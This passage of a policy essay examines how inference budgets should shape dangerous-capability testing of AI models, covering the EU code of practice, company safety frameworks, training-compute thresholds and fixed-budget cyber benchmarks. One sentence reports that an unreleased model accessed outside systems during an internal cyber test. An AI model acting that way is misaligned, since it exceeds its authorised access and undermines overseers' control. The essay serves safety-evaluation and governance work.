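A developer may not need to test up to the budget where scores stop rising. If the attackers it worries about could spend only $1,000 per task, testing at $1,000 is enough, even if scores would keep rising with more spending. If they could spend $10 million and the developer can't, it has to estimate the results at that budget from cheaper runs. AISI is working on ways to make such forecasts, but nobody has yet shown that they hold across several tenfold increases in budget for dangerous tasks.

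### Whose budget should the test match?

In the position paper *Position*, staff at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe the limit of what a model could ever do as an increasingly elusive target (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026). They report that developers increasingly ask instead, "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" *Eliciting* a capability means doing the technical work needed to bring it out, such as by writing better prompts, adding tools or allowing more tokens.

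Under this approach, the developer first describes the attacker. The European Union's code of practice contains a description that developers could use, although it was written to set standards for protecting systems against intruders. It describes about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If they spent a tenth of that maximum on inference, they would have 1,000 times as much as a tester with €100. They could spend it all on one difficult step or spread it over hundreds of attempts, and the test should cover both.

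Wealthy and ordinary misusers call for different responses. Millions of people can afford an ability that appears after $50 of inference, and most of them could never have hired a hacker. Far fewer can spend $10 million, and many of those could already pay skilled people to do the work. An ability that appears only at $10 million may still be serious, especially if the model is faster or better than those people, but it is weaker evidence of the harm an ordinary account holder could do. A developer that treated both cases alike would either ignore real dangers or restrict a model for everyone because of what a few governments could afford.

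Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that models with downloadable weights become less dangerous if high performance requires a lot of inference, because each user has to pay for it. Stolen weights become less useful for the same reason. Goemans and colleagues worry that extra inference lets weaker open models catch up with stronger closed ones, so that a malicious user no longer needs to get past a company's safeguards. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

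Both arguments can be right. An open model that needs a lot of inference is less dangerous than an equally capable model that is cheap to run, because fewer people can afford to use it. But it is more dangerous with a large inference budget than with a small one. DeepSeek's extra tokens would deter nobody, but a 10,000-fold increase would exclude most people.

### What the rules and company frameworks require

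The EU's code is the most specific of the current rules. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and lists "adapting test-time compute" as one way to do this. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario under study, and match the tools and scaffolds that they expect users to have.

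The code also requires "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It sets no number of tokens or attempts, which is sensible because the right numbers change quickly, but this makes it easy for a company to decide that a modest budget is adequate. The only figure it gives is a period of at least 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A month-long run would use all of that time before anyone had analyzed the result, and a fault in the test software could mean starting again.

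Under the code, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on a set of "light-weight benchmarks" must be no more than negligibly higher. The AISI study suggests that two models can score the same on a small inference budget even when one can do much more on a large one. The code does require a safety margin for measurement errors, and the exemption doesn't apply if the company knows of differences that could materially raise the risk. Running the benchmarks at two budgets would make the comparison considerably safer.

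Companies' own frameworks are looser about budgets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards "any one-time capability elicitation" in a frontier model as a lower bound. That is the right way to read a test score, but the company still has to decide how far above the score to assume the model's real ability lies. The framework combines "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with less frequent "Deep Dives". This would suit a policy of testing every model on a small budget and a few on a very large one.

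These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them. Those reports would be a natural place to state the inference budget behind each conclusion, and the reviewers could ask whether that budget matched the threat.

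Companies' testing practices are sometimes more informative than the policies. OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series give pass@12 scores, estimated from 16 runs, on hacking exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At least some safety tests already go well beyond a single short attempt. But without knowing the number of tokens per attempt, an outsider can't tell whether 12 attempts came anywhere near what a real attacker would use.

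### Do training-compute thresholds still work?

Before anyone tests a model, some laws determine whether it needs scrutiny by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. These thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training FLOP before training begins, and most developers never come near the threshold.

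Ord argues that inference scaling could break this approach. As a rule of thumb, he treats each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then gain the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute, and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its actual training compute would be well under the EU threshold, even though it performed like a model well over it.

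Ord points out that current compute thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If they also counted inference, the same downloaded model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which users would run the most inference. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models specially trained to benefit from long inference, but concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

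He also acknowledges that many ways of using extra inference stop helping at some point. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's governance program, examined whether developers could get around such limits by scaling inference, and how much these plateaus would protect against that. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

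The analysis groups published benchmark results by training compute and averages the ten best scores at each level of inference. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the group trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and the group trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases), though Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4. By these figures, inference is a slightly better substitute for training than Ord assumed, and 10,000 times as much inference would be worth more than three tenfold increases in training compute.

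Any reassurance therefore has to come from scores levelling off as inference budgets grow. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to inference compute in every period examined, and more training compute gave higher scores at every inference budget. In one pair of OpenAI models released together, the larger used nine times as much training compute and gained about five times as many points per extra token on a scientific coding benchmark. The smaller model gained more per token on an easier benchmark. If that pattern is general, extra inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute on the hard tasks that matter most for safety.

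I find this only partly reassuring. The plateaus come mostly from question-and-answer benchmarks, where a score has to flatten as it nears 100%. The averages also compare different models rather than following one model as its budget grows. On AISI's cyber exercises, where agents can test their own work, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off.

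A developer can also get around the thresholds by having a model think at length about many problems, then training the next model on the best answers. Repeating the process could produce much stronger models of about the same size. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this are in place, since inference is getting cheaper and developers increasingly build small models that are cheap to run. But the data can't show whether any company is doing it.

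Training compute still works as a simple first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine, but it is much weaker evidence that models below the threshold are safe. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter raised a different concern about the filter in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the strictest duties, and they wrote that a threshold suited to a handful of models when the Act passed might soon stop serving its purpose. OpenAI already separates the question of which models to examine from the question of whether they are safe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't.

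### The case for a small, fixed budget

Large budgets make it harder to compare models. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, argues for a small budget that is the same for every model and fully disclosed. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which builds its own cybersecurity models, and tested them on 171 steps from 40 hacking challenges. Each model had one attempt at each step, with at most five actions, 200,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens. Anyone with the public benchmark and a similar scaffold can repeat the test.

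He criticizes company system cards for reporting the best of many attempts, or scores with long reasoning, without giving the token limits, turn limits and scaffold. Readers can't tell how much of the difference between two such scores comes from the models. An earlier version of his test allowed three attempts with hundreds of interactions each. The strongest models now solve more than 80% of those challenges, so the larger budget no longer separates them, but the smaller one still does.

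This argument is good for choosing between models that will run on a small budget, but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous. One model in the comparison, Kolibri-1, used up its five actions without giving an answer on 117 of the 171 steps. The audit found that the model was often exploring without getting closer to an answer, so more actions might not have helped much, but the test can't show whether they would have. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the steps, compared with 56.1% for the largest Alias model, but this doesn't show that Opus would be the less dangerous of the two if someone had a week to use it.

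Mayoral-Vilches calls his own numbers a floor and accepts the companies' scores as "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance". But a pass@12 score is an upper bound only for an attacker who stops at 12 attempts of the same length. One with 100 attempts, longer runs or a better scaffold may do better.

A developer can serve both purposes by always including one small, standard budget on the curve. Other laboratories can compare models at that budget, while the developer bases the safety decision on the part of the curve that matches the attacker's budget. The standard budget also keeps new results comparable with old ones when the largest budget the developer can run changes.

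### Paying for the larger tests

The cost of measuring the curve depends heavily on the largest inference budget it has to cover. Five runs at each of 100 tasks with 50 million tokens per run would use 25 billion tokens, or $50,000 at $2 per million. That is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models but a large one for a university group. At $10 million per run, one run at each of the 100 tasks would cost $1 billion. Nobody will do that for every release, so evaluators will have to use a few carefully chosen tasks at the largest budgets and accept wide margins of error.

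Delay is harder to reduce, because more money doesn't shorten a run whose steps depend on one another. A developer can start with intermediate versions of the model and run different tasks at the same time. If the results are still incomplete when it wants to release, it has to decide what to assume about the missing part. In the earlier example, a test at 10 million tokens would give a horizon of about five hours, below the eight-hour threshold. If the curve is still rising at that point and attackers can easily afford twice as many tokens, the developer has good reason to add the safeguards anyway, because attackers might run the larger test first if it waits for proof.

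Even a generous test can miss later improvements in scaffolds, which cost little and spread freely once someone publishes them. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch public benchmarks and forums for new methods, and retest released models when one appears. They accept that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold or extra inference can achieve, but argue that more people will be able to reach dangerous results as models improve.

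They also consider having cloud companies look for unusual bursts of inference, perhaps combined with automatic checks for dangerous content and the customer's verified identity. This would catch only misuse that needs an exceptional amount of computation. The example model crossed its threshold at $42 per task, which is too little for any cloud company to notice.
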